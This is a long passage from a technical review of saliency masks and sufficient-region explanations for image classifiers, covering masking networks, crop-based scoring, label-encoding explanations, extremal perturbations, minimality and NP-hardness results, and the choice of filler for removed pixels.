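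A further doubt is that the encoder can already recognise the ImageNet classes, so a mask might show where the encoder detects a dog rather than where the classifier does. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masking network may have biases of its own. They trained one from random weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, and obtained clear masks, though they judged these only by eye. On ImageNet, the masks for AlexNet were larger than those for the other two classifiers, even though all three masking networks used the same encoder. The masks therefore depend on the classifier to some extent, but these results don't measure how much.

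### Scoring a mask by its crop

To measure how well a mask shows a sufficient region, Dabkowski and Gal draw the tightest rectangle around the kept pixels, crop the photograph to it, and enlarge the crop to the classifier's input size. With a for the crop's share of the image area and p for the probability that the classifier gives the class on the crop, their saliency metric is

$$s(a, p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

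Lower values are better. A crop that covers a quarter of the image and gets a probability of 0.9 scores log 0.25 − log 0.9 = −1.39 + 0.11 = −1.28. The whole image at the same probability scores 0.11. The floor of 0.05 prevents very small crops from dominating the results.

A crop contains no filler and no mask edges, so an adversarial pattern in the mask cannot produce a good score. But the metric doesn't require the classifier to remain confident. A crop of 5% of the image with a probability of 0.1 scores −0.69, which is better than the −0.59 for a crop of half the image with a probability of 0.9. The crop can also restore a lot of the background that the mask removed. If the mask keeps two faces in opposite corners, the crop is almost the whole photograph.

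Enlarging the crop makes the object bigger, which can help the classifier, so part of a good score may come from zooming in. GoogLeNet's score, where lower is better, averages 1.366 for the whole image and 0.645 for a central box covering half the area. The box's smaller area accounts for 0.693 of the difference. Without that advantage the box would average 1.338, so GoogLeNet still did slightly better on the box than on the whole image.

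### The results and a later test

Dabkowski and Gal's masking network processes more than 100 images a second on a standard graphics card. They report a localisation error of 36.9% on GoogLeNet, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, but this test favours objectives that reward covering the whole object. The saliency metric, where lower is better, measures sufficiency more closely. The network scored 0.318, almost as well as the boxes that people had drawn around the objects, at 0.284. But Dabkowski and Gal did not report this metric for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, so the paper doesn't show that the network finds better sufficient regions than a search does.

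In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) tested the masking network that Dabkowski and Gal had released, using a ResNet classifier and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The network's localisation error was much higher, at 47.8%, but its saliency metric was much better, at 0.076.

| Region | Localisation error, 2017 (GoogLeNet, %) | Saliency metric, 2017 | Localisation error, 2018 (ResNet, %) | Saliency metric, 2018 |
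|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.366 | 59.7 | 1.029 |
| Central box | 46.3 | 0.645 | 46.9 | 0.414 |
| Gradient map | 41.7 | 0.451 | 52.1 | 0.577 |
| Masking network | 36.9 | 0.318 | 47.8 | 0.076 |
| Human-drawn boxes | 0.0 | 0.284 | 0.0 | 0.392 |

Using a different classifier explains part of the difference in the metric, because ResNet is more confident than GoogLeNet on whole images, which lowers the scores of most regions. It doesn't explain the higher localisation error, because Dabkowski and Gal had measured 36.7% for their own ResNet-50 masks. The released network may differ from the one in the paper, or the cut-off that turns a mask into a box may be different. Dabkowski and Gal used 0.5, whereas Chang and colleagues give tuned cut-offs for three other heatmap methods but none for the masking network. The gradient map's error also rose by about 10 points, so the increase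 isn't unique to the masking network.

Smaller boxes would produce this pattern, since they lower the metric and overlap less with a box around the whole object. Neither paper reports box sizes, so this is a guess.

The network beat the central box on the metric by 0.33 in the first test and 0.34 in the second, while the human-drawn boxes' lead over the central box shrank from 0.36 to 0.02. Dabkowski and Gal averaged the metric over all boxes when a photograph had several, but Chang and colleagues don't describe what they did. It would be unwise to conclude from the second test's scores, 0.076 for the network and 0.392 for the human-drawn boxes, that the network finds better evidence than people do.

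Chang and colleagues also ran their own version of Fong and Vedaldi's search on 1,000 of the images. It scored 1.097 with a blur and 0.912 with random colours, about as badly as using the whole image. One stray speck far from the object is enough to stretch the rectangle, so scattered masks score very badly on this metric. The scores still support the claim that a trained network produces cleaner masks.

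The masking network can miss parts of an image that seem to matter to the classifier. In one of their examples, a photograph of a tench (a kind of fish), it left out the net around the fish. Their own per-image search, which fills the holes with generated content, highlighted part of the net.

### Can a mask give away the answer?

A masking network takes the whole photograph as input, so it could recognise the object and encode its class in the position or shape of the mask. The mask would then score well even if the pixels it left visible provided no evidence for that class.

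Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrate this with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector chooses pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. When allowed only one pixel from each image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, L2X still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel's brightness is not enough to tell ten digits apart, but the selector can signal the digit through the pixel's position. For example, it could keep a pixel in one place for every 3 and in another for every 7, and the predictor would learn which digit each place stands for.

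They prove that the training rewards this. If the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of pixels kept never keeps more than one.

To detect such codes, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with each pixel removed with probability one half. These random masks contain no code, so EVAL-X has to classify from the pixel values. They also trained a new selector, REAL-X, with a predictor that learns from random masks in the same way. The table compares these methods and INVASE, which also trains a selector and predictor together.

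| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Accuracy for L2X falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. EVAL-X was trained on almost no images with only one pixel left, so some of this drop might reflect poor training, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

The strongest form of this objection does not apply to Dabkowski and Gal, because their classifier is frozen and can't learn that a pixel in a certain corner means "seal". Jethani and colleagues instead fault their method because the classifier never saw masked images in training and may respond to them unpredictably. In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) describe this as a dilemma, since a frozen classifier is open to artefacts and a retrained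 one is open to codes.

A frozen classifier could still react to the shape of a mask. A dog-shaped window in a blurred image might look like a dog, whatever is inside it. Dabkowski and Gal's random reference images and smoothness penalty partly address this, as does the difficulty of learning a trick that works on every photograph. The destroying term should also help, because a mask and its inverse have the same outline. If the outline alone suggested a dog, the classifier would still detect one after the dog was removed, and the objective would penalise the mask. Their best evidence is the score of 0.318 on the crop test. A rectangular crop of real pixels has no such outline, so that score would be hard to reach if the masks worked mainly by their shape.

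Freezing the classifier doesn't prevent a subtler problem. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, say that an explanation encodes if knowing which region the method chose tells us more about the label than the pixels in that region do. With y for the label, v for the chosen region, a for its pixel values and E_v = 1 for the event that the method chose v, this means

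$$q(y \mid x_v = a, E_v = 1) \ne q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

They built images from four patches, with colours on the left and photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The label depended on the upper animal if the top left patch was blue and on the lower animal if it was red. They trained REAL-X to keep one patch per image, and it always kept the animal that determined the label, leaving out the colour. Someone who sees only a dog in the lower corner can't tell that the red patch is why the label depended on that dog.

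REAL-X still encoded, even though its predictor, like a frozen classifier, cannot adapt to the selector. A destroying term wouldn't catch this either, because once the relevant animal is gone, the colour and the other animal carry no information about the label. Puli and colleagues confirm that these explanations get the best score on an existing test based on the remaining pixels. They propose a score, STRIPE-X, that subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of region. In their experiment, it ranked all the encoding explanations below the non-encoding ones. The limit of one patch made some omission unavoidable here, but a strong area penalty could have a similar effect.

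Puli and colleagues leave explanations that have access to the label for later work, so their definition doesn't quite fit Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, which receives the class as an input.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set an even stricter condition, that the probability of choosing a region may depend only on the values inside it. They illustrate the problem with two features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label.

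| Features | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

Anyone who knows this scheme can recover the label every time, although the selector never shows both features. Their method, SUWR, avoids this by starting with every feature hidden. It selects what to reveal next using only what it has already revealed, and it cannot hide a revealed feature again. They prove that such a selector leaks nothing.

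This condition is too strict for a smallest sufficient region. Even an exact search would violate it, because identifying the smallest region requires comparing it with the rest of the image. The condition makes sense when a predictor must work from the selected features alone. A person who wants to understand a fixed classifier usually has the whole photograph and its classification already, so the mask can't reveal the classification to them. They need to know whether the kept pixels produce the prediction, which they can test with a crop or several fillers.

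Codes are a more serious problem when researchers retrain a classifier on masked images to compare explanation methods. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine classifying whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object. If the researchers delete the marked pixels and retrain, the new classifier can use the position of the hole to classify the image. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation appears to have missed the evidence. They suggest filling the hole so that its shape is hard to detect. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the problem by choosing the deleted patches without regard to the image or its class.

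EVAL-X can be fooled too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews made by picking words that tend to occur with the predicted label. They use nothing from the classifier except that label, yet they passed the EVAL-X check at lengths from 10 to 100 words.

Qin and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by adding a third network, which reconstructs a complete image from the selected pixels. The frozen classifier then classifies the reconstruction, which is a more natural input. But the reconstructing network is trained together with the selector, so it could in principle learn a code, such as drawing a 7 whenever a certain pixel is selected. Qin and colleagues fill the unselected pixels with values drawn from the training images, which should make it harder to tell which positions were selected.

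### Masks for every class at once

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a masking network that returns a separate mask for every class in a single pass, so it doesn't need to be told which class to explain. They built it on DeepLabV3, a network designed for outlining objects, but trained it from random weights so that it would start with no knowledge of outlines. The classifiers they explained, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, can assign several classes to one photograph.

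Their objective has four parts, like Dabkowski and Gal's, but two differ in important ways. The destroying term favours masks that leave the classifier as unsure as possible about all classes once the region is removed. Dabkowski and Gal's term requires only a low probability for the requested class, which a mask can also achieve by making a cat look like a dog. The area term still favours small masks, but it adds a penalty if the mask for a class in the photograph is smaller than a minimum size or larger than a maximum. It also shrinks the masks of classes that are absent from the photograph, which serves the same purpose as the fake labels.

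Stalder and colleagues compared the two objectives on VOC-2007, a dataset with 20 classes. They applied the masks for different classes to photographs that contained cats and recorded the average probability that VGG-16 assigned to "cat".

| Mask applied | New objective (%) | Dabkowski and Gal's objective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Cat | 60.6 | 72.6 |
| Dog | 6.3 | 59.2 |
| Car | 6.2 | 36.3 |

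With the older objective, even the mask for "dog" left most of the cat visible. The cat masks it produced preserved the prediction better but were larger and less specific. This comparison tests the objective, not the original system, because Stalder and colleagues could not use the original network with their classifiers. They trained their own design with the older objective and adjusted some of the settings.

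Dabkowski and Gal's network took 8 seconds to mask 210 photographs, while the 2019 search by Fong and colleagues took almost six hours, or about 102 seconds per photograph. However, the network first needed up to 12 hours of training on this dataset. With 12 hours of training, it saves time only when explaining more than about 420 photographs.

Stalder and colleagues replace removed pixels with black, so they lose the protection that random reference images provide. They acknowledge that a black background can mislead the classifiers and that an entirely black image gets fairly high scores for all classes. The results vary with the classifier and the dataset. On COCO with ResNet-50, the masks matched human outlines on 65.3% of the image area, less than the 70.4% that an empty mask would match.

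In one photograph without a bottle, VGG-16 gave "bottle" a probability above 60%, and the masking network produced a clear mask for it. This is encouraging because the masking network had learned from the correct labels and could have left the mask empty. But in a few photographs, its strongest mask was for a class that the classifier did not rank first. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the masking network may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier. If so, its masks in those cases show what is in the photograph rather than what the classifier used.

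## How small can the region be made, and can the smallest one be found?

The 2017 methods keep a region small by penalizing its area. Probability, area and smoothness have no common unit, so the weight on area sets how much probability the search will give up to remove one more cell from the region. In the three-patch example, the preservation game keeps B and C when the weight is 0.2 but only A when it is 0.4. Neither the image nor the classifier gives a reason to prefer one weight over the other.

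Using the same weight for every photograph doesn't hold them to the same standard either. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for each tenth of the image. In one photograph, the best mask covering a tenth reaches a probability of 0.95, and doubling its area would add 0.01. In another, the best mask of that size reaches 0.55, and doubling its area would add 0.15. The search stops at a tenth in both cases, and someone comparing the two masks can't tell that only the first keeps a confident prediction.

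In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi objected that the three terms are "not commensurate" and proposed a search that doesn't trade them against each other.

### Fixing the area first

Their search has two steps. The first fixes the area at a fraction a of the image's N pixels and looks for the mask of that area with the highest output:

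$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = aN} S_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

Here S_c is the raw score for class c, before softmax, and 𝓜 is a set of masks that are all smooth enough. The second step repeats this for several areas and takes the smallest one whose mask reaches a chosen score S₀:

$$a^* = \min\{a : S_c(\Phi(x; m_a)) \ge S_0\}$$

Fong and colleagues call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation. For the three patches, with probability instead of the raw score, the first step gives the following.

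| Number of patches | Best choice | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.05 |
| 1 | A | 0.60 |
| 2 | B, C | 0.95 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.9 then selects B and C, and a threshold of 0.5 selects A. The user still has to choose a threshold, but can state its meaning in advance and apply it equally to every photograph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, also says that fixing the area avoids sensitivity to the weight.

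Patch A is the best single patch but isn't in the best pair. Fong and colleagues say that larger areas reveal more of the image in order of decreasing importance, but they optimise each mask separately, so a larger mask might not contain the smaller one.

The experiments on VGG16 tested masks covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. If the method reports 20%, we know only that the mask it found at 10% fell short, and a mask of 11% might have been enough. Each area also needs its own search of 1,600 steps, compared with 300 steps in total for the 2017 method.

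S₀ is set to the score of the unedited photograph. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best mask reached this score by keeping about 15% of the image visible, and even exceeded it. Blurring the best 20% instead lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image.

The raw score is a questionable way to find a sufficient region, because the prediction also depends on the scores of the other classes. If the whole photograph scores 20 for "porcupine" and 15 for the runner-up, a region that scores 20 and 21 for the same two classes would pass the test even though the classifier no longer predicts "porcupine". A search for what is enough for a decision should therefore check the probability too.

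### How the search holds the area fixed

Gradient methods can't easily search under an exact constraint on the mask's area, so Fong and colleagues penalize masks of the wrong area instead. They sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list of zeros followed by ones, with the right number of each for the target area. The penalty R_a(m) is the sum of the squared differences.

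Take an image of five pixels with the mask 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0 and a target area of 40%, or two pixels.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ideal list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The penalty is 0.22. Reducing it by gradient descent raises the two largest values towards 1 and lowers the others towards 0. A penalty on the average alone would be zero for a mask with 0.4 everywhere, which partly blurs the whole image and selects no region, whereas the sorted penalty for that mask is 1.20.

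The search then maximises S_c(Φ(x; m)) − λR_a(m). This reintroduces a weight, λ, but its exact value matters little as long as it is large, because the search is meant to satisfy the constraint almost exactly, however much that lowers the score. Fong and colleagues start with λ = 300 and double it twice during the search.

They also build smoothness into the mask instead of charging for it. The usual way to smooth a mask is to replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, but this weakens small regions. If a row of cells is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and each neighbour counts half as much as the centre, averaging gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so no pixel is fully kept any more. They take the largest weighted value instead of the average:

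$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u - v)\, \bar{m}(v)$$

where m̄ is the mask before smoothing and k is the weight at each distance, with k(0) = 1. The row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. They prove that the result is never lower than the original mask at any pixel and never changes more steeply than k does.

A true maximum passes gradients back to only one cell at a time, so in practice the method uses a soft version that lies between the maximum and the average. The smoothness of the masks also conflicts slightly with the area penalty, since soft edges contain values between 0 and 1, so the masks are only nearly binary.

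*Extremal Contours* (2025) describes a method that optimises a smooth contour around the region instead of a mask. By default the method adapts the weight on area, but the user can set a fixed target area instead. As the target area shrinks, the region preserves less of the network's description of the image, so the user still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

### Does a larger region always give a higher output?

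If a larger area can lower the best achievable score, a region's size is a poor guide to how much evidence it holds. Fong and colleagues checked whether this happens on the ImageNet validation images by comparing the best masks at different areas below a*. For 98.45% of the images, the score never fell as the area grew. They conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence steadily.

This figure is less impressive than it looks. The test leaves out areas above a*, where the score must sometimes fall. In the porcupine photograph, for example, the region kept at 15% scored higher than the whole image, so the score must drop somewhere between 15% and 100%. If the test used the same six areas as the other experiments, every image with an a* of 5% or 10% also passed automatically, because it had at most one area below a* and so no two scores to compare.

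The result also doesn't mean that a given region stays sufficient when pixels are added. When Kelly and Chockler restored a few more pixels to a sufficient set for a ladybug, the classification changed to newt. Fong and colleagues choose the best mask separately for each mask size, so their search can avoid such pixels.

The definition of a* implies that no smaller mask reaches the threshold, which would make the mask at a* a smallest sufficient region among smooth masks. This holds only if the search finds the true maximum at every area, which gradient search on a neural network can't guarantee. We can confirm that a mask is sufficient by running the classifier once, but a failed search at a smaller area doesn't prove that no smaller sufficient mask exists.

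### Smallest and subset-minimal

Guarantees are easier to analyze if we drop the soft masks and treat each pixel or patch as either kept or removed. The task is then to find a small sufficient set among the 2^d possible subsets of the d pixels or patches.

In the three-patch example with a threshold of 0.5, B and C together are subset-minimal but not the smallest sufficient set, because A alone is enough. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses a logical rule with the same structure, "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", to distinguish the two ideas. The difference in size can be arbitrarily large. For the rule "x₁, or all of x₂ to x₁₀₀", one subset-minimal set has a single member and the other has 99.

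A third property is weaker than both. A sufficient set is 1-minimal if removing any single member makes it insufficient. For a monotonic classifier, a 1-minimal set is also subset-minimal, because removing more pixels cannot raise the output. With other classifiers, three pixels might be sufficient together, and one of them sufficient alone, even though no pair is sufficient. The set of three would then be 1-minimal but not subset-minimal.

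The work needed to check the three properties directly also differs enormously. The table assumes a sufficient region of 20 pixels in a 28-by-28 image.

| Property | Sets that must be insufficient | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1-minimal | the region with one pixel removed | 20 |
| Subset-minimal | every smaller part of the region | 1,048,575 |
| Smallest | every set of fewer than 20 pixels | more than 10³⁷ |

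### Removing one pixel at a time

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) propose a stepwise search for what they call sufficient input subsets. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its derivatives. It replaces each removed pixel with that pixel's average value over the dataset.

1. Start with the whole image. For each remaining pixel, run the classifier with that pixel removed as well.
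2. Remove the pixel whose loss leaves the output highest, and record it.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until no pixels are left.
4. Starting from an empty image, put the pixels back in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the output reaches the threshold. These pixels form the first sufficient subset.
5. Remove that subset for good and repeat the whole procedure on the remaining pixels. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold by themselves.

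In the three-patch example at a threshold of 0.5, the search first removes A, because this leaves an output of 0.95. B and C are then tied, so suppose it removes B and then C. The search then adds patches back in reverse order. C alone gives 0.10, and C with B gives 0.95, so the first subset is B and C. The remaining patch, A, gives 0.60 alone, so the search returns the smallest sufficient region as its second subset.

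Carter and colleagues prove that each subset is 1-minimal. Suppose a subset had five pixels and four of them were sufficient. When the removal reached those five pixels, it would have removed the one that left the highest output. The remaining four would have been sufficient, so step 4 would have stopped there instead of at five. This argument covers only the removal of one pixel at a time, so it doesn't show that the subset is subset-minimal, the property Carter and colleagues set out to achieve.

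They also prove that removing all the subsets in the collection together brings the output below the threshold. The collection as a whole is therefore a destroying region, though often a larger one than necessary. In the example, it contains all three patches, but removing A and B would be enough.

The output can recover after falling below the threshold, so step 3 continues until nothing is left. Carter and colleagues show this for a handwritten 9 with a threshold of 0.7. Stopping when the output first fell below the threshold, as Zhou and colleagues' earlier procedure does, would have kept a large part of the digit. The full search found a much smaller set, with a probability of 0.704.

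The procedure takes a lot of computation. A single sweep requires 307,720 runs of the classifier for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, and about 1.26 billion for a standard ImageNet photograph of 50,176 pixels. The runs within each round can happen in parallel, but the rounds must happen one after another.

Some biological data, unlike most image data, comes with a known right answer about which features matter. Carter and colleagues applied the method to 422 neural networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The subsets it found matched the known binding patterns significantly better than subsets from the other methods they tried. This suggests the stepwise search often finds real evidence, though DNA sequences of 101 letters are much easier to search than photographs.

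### Removing groups at a time

Programmers have a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want the shortest part that still crashes it. They use delta debugging, which tries to discard large groups of items first and single items only when necessary. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to image classifiers.

They remove parts of the network's internal representation of the image rather than pixels. In a convolutional network, these parts are feature maps, the grids of numbers in the last convolutional layer that record where the network detected each of its learned patterns. In a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, the parts are the network's internal descriptions of patches. They remove a feature map or patch description by setting it to zero, so they don't need a reference image.

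1. Split the remaining units into two groups.
2. Remove one group and run the rest of the network. If the top class stays the same, discard the group for good and return to step 1. Otherwise restore it and try the next group.
3. If no group can go, double the number of groups, up to one unit per group, and try again.
4. Stop when the groups are single units and none of them can go.

Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units, where the prediction needs units 2 and 4. The search discards units 5 to 8 together, then unit 1, then unit 3. This takes 11 tests, while the sweep of Carter and colleagues would take 36.

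The result can depend on the grouping. If the first split of the three patches separates A from B and C, the search at a threshold of 0.5 discards A and ends with B and C. If the first split separates C from A and B, it discards C, then B, and ends with A.

Khadka and colleagues introduce the method as a search for the smallest subset, but they guarantee only a 1-minimal one and acknowledge the difference. Even this weaker guarantee is doubtful for some networks. In ResNet-50 and similar networks, each feature map adds independently to the class scores, so the method tests each map only once. Suppose three maps contribute +2, +2 and −2.5 to the top class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 1.5. Removing either of the first two maps would make the lead −0.5, so the search keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either of the first two maps could now be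 removed, but the search does not test them again. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would restore the guarantee.

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other methods that build heatmaps from internal features, using eight networks and 2,000 ImageNet images. DD-CAM scored best in 15 of 18 comparisons, which covered six measures for each of three groups of networks. One measure, the average drop, is how much confidence the classifier loses when given only the highlighted part of the image.

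| Networks | Average drop, DD-CAM | Average drop, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, independent maps | 0.139 | 0.151 |
| Convolutional, interacting maps | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| Vision transformers | 0.083 | 0.138 |

The advantage is small for convolutional networks and larger for transformers. DD-CAM took between 46 and 166 times as long as Grad-CAM, the most widely used of the alternatives.

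On 1,000 chest X-rays with abnormalities outlined by radiologists, DD-CAM's heatmaps scored 0.263 for overlap with the outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.181 for the next best method. This is a clear improvement, but most of the combined area of the heatmaps and outlines still doesn't overlap. Agreement with radiologists also isn't evidence about what the network used.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the heatmap. The selected feature maps are enough for the prediction, but the pixels highlighted in the heatmap may not be, because DD-CAM produces the heatmap by averaging those maps and enlarging the result, and each value in a feature map can depend on a large part of the photograph.

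In 2019, Fong and colleagues used the fixed-area search to find a small set of feature maps in GoogLeNet that preserved the class score. For a photograph of a Leonberg dog, 25 of the 528 maps in one layer were enough. Khadka and colleagues call their later method the first to apply minimal sufficiency to a network's internal features, but the 2019 work had already done something very similar.

### What is provably hard

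None of these searches guarantees the smallest region, and the mathematical reason is NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. One problem in this family is to decide whether any choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. Nobody has found a fast method for this problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

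Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is NP-hard, even with a single fixed reference image. For an image with n pixels, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above 0. The entire image is always within a factor of n of the smallest set, so a fast method could guarantee little better than that.

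Bassan and colleagues (2026) show that finding even a subset-minimal set is NP-hard when one reference image is used. They prove this by turning a logical formula into a classifier.

1. Take a formula with n variables and check whether it is true when every variable is true. If so, there is nothing left to do.
2. Otherwise, build a network that gives a positive answer if the formula is true or if all n inputs are 1. Such a network is easy to construct.
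3. Let the image be all ones and the reference image all zeros. Keeping a set of pixels then means setting those variables to true and the others to false.
4. The whole image is sufficient, because all its inputs are 1. A smaller set is sufficient only if its true and false values satisfy the formula.

A subset-minimal set is therefore the whole image exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast way to find subset-minimal sets would also give a fast way to check whether a formula can be satisfied.

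The same construction shows why 1-minimal sets are much easier to find. If the image becomes insufficient whenever a single pixel is removed, a stepwise search could stop immediately and return the whole image. A sufficient set of five pixels might still exist, but the search would have to go through many insufficient sets to reach it.

### One replacement or all of them

So far, a region has counted as sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the other pixels are replaced with one particular filler. A much stricter definition requires the prediction to stay the same for every possible replacement of those pixels. Bassan and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of region baseline sufficient and the second robust sufficient.

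Under the strict definition, a set is sufficient whatever values the other pixels take, so it stays sufficient when a pixel from the photograph is added, because that pixel's actual value was one of the possibilities. Stepwise removal therefore finds a subset-minimal set with only one test per pixel. But each test is hard, because it must show that no replacement of the other pixels would change the prediction.

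| | One reference image | Every replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one region | one run of the classifier | hard for neural networks |
| Finding a subset-minimal region | NP-hard | one test per pixel |
| Finding the smallest region | NP-hard | believed harder still |

An intermediate definition draws the other pixels at random and requires the prediction to hold with a high enough probability. This definition again lacks the convenient property, as a small example from the 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues shows. Suppose a classifier is positive if at least one of two inputs is 1, and the first input is 0 and the second is 1. If both are drawn at random, the answer is positive three times in four. Keeping the first input at its actual value of 0 lowers this to one in two, so keeping more of the image makes the prediction less certain.

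The task is provably easier when one set of features must explain a whole dataset, with sufficiency averaged over the examples. Removing features step by step then finds a subset-minimal set in a reasonable time, even for neural networks. This could be useful for medical records, where each feature has a fixed meaning, but much less useful for photographs, where a seal can appear anywhere in the image.

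These theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode logical puzzles. A classifier trained on photographs may be much easier to search. Kelly and colleagues therefore accept an approximate answer. Their program, ReX, repeatedly divides the image into four parts, tests them and starts again with a different random division. The final set is always sufficient with the chosen filler, but it may not be the smallest.

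The smallest sufficient set can sometimes be found exactly if the image is divided into large pieces. With a 7 by 7 grid of patches, one can test every single patch, then every pair, then every triple, and so on, stopping at the first success. This takes at most 19,650 runs for sets of up to three patches and about 2.1 million for sets of up to five. At 1,000 runs a second, the longer search takes 36 minutes. The set it finds is guaranteed to be the smallest for that grid, filler and threshold, which none of the faster methods can guarantee.

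### Training the classifier to give its own region

Instead of searching for a region after training, the 2025 paper by Bassan and colleagues trains the classifier to output one. The network returns a prediction along with a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and the pixels with numbers of at least 0.5 form the region. During training, the network also classifies a second version of the image in which only those pixels keep their values. The training objective is

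$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, the second rewards giving the same prediction for the second version, and the third is the sum of the pixel numbers, which keeps the region small. λ is set to 1 and ξ is tuned, so the objective again includes a size penalty with an arbitrary weight.

In the main experiment, an attacker replaces the second version's unselected pixels, searching for values that change the prediction. The table gives the average region size and the percentage of test images whose prediction the attack did not change. The other methods explain ordinary networks.

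| Method | MNIST size (%) | MNIST survival (%) | ImageNet size (%) | ImageNet survival (%) | ImageNet time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51 | 20.29 | 88.94 | 118.6 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.35 | 98.08 | 0.15 | 77.32 | 262.4 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 40.36 | 97.56 | 78.97 | 90.92 | 266.5 |
| Self-explaining network | 1.42 | 99.28 | 0.46 | 80.88 | about 0.0001 |

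Anchors, an earlier method, looks for features that keep the prediction the same with high probability. The self-explaining network is more than a million times faster than the others because it outputs the region along with the prediction. But it is a different classifier, so someone who needs to explain an existing one would have to replace it. Its accuracy was 4.7% lower on ImageNet and 0.15% higher on MNIST.

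In the tests of these tiny regions, the attacker could change each unselected pixel by at most 0.12, about an eighth of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the rest of the photograph stayed clearly visible. A region of 0.46% that passes this test protects the prediction against small disturbances elsewhere, but the network might not recognise anything from those pixels alone. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no harmful replacement exists.

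A second experiment on MNIST shows how much the choice of replacement matters. When Bassan and colleagues trained the network with black in place of the unselected pixels, its regions grew from 1.42% to 23.69% of the image, or from about 11 pixels to 186. The prediction stayed the same on 96.52% of test images. With regions from the sufficient-input-subsets method and the same black filler, it stayed the same on only 46.1%, probably because that search had used a different filler.

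With random values in place of the unselected pixels, the network's regions shrank to 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and the prediction stayed the same on 99.11% of test images. The brightness of five pixels seems too little to tell ten digits apart. The same network chooses the pixels and classifies the result, so it may be encoding the digit in their positions, as L2X did. A separately trained evaluator like EVAL-X could check this.

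## What should replace the pixels that are removed?

In the MNIST experiment above, the region shrank from almost a quarter of the image to less than 1% when random values replaced black as the filler. So the size of a region means little unless we know what filled the rest of the image.

No filler is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may suggest grass, which could raise the probability of "giraffe". Blurring adds less, but a blurred seashore or mountain range stays recognisable because it consists mainly of large, smooth shapes. A filler with a sharp border also adds an edge that wasn't in the photograph, and image classifiers respond to edges.

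Agarwal used 1,000 photographs of birds to measure how much evidence different fillers leave behind. One network outlined each bird, and a standard ImageNet classifier then classified the photograph with the area inside the outline filled in. The last column of the table shows how often the classifier still gave the correct class.

| Filler | What it leaves | What it adds | Still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
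| None | everything | nothing | 92.3 |
| Blur | large shapes and colours | smears | 26.4 |
| Flat grey | the outline of the hole | edges and a uniform surface | 13.3 |
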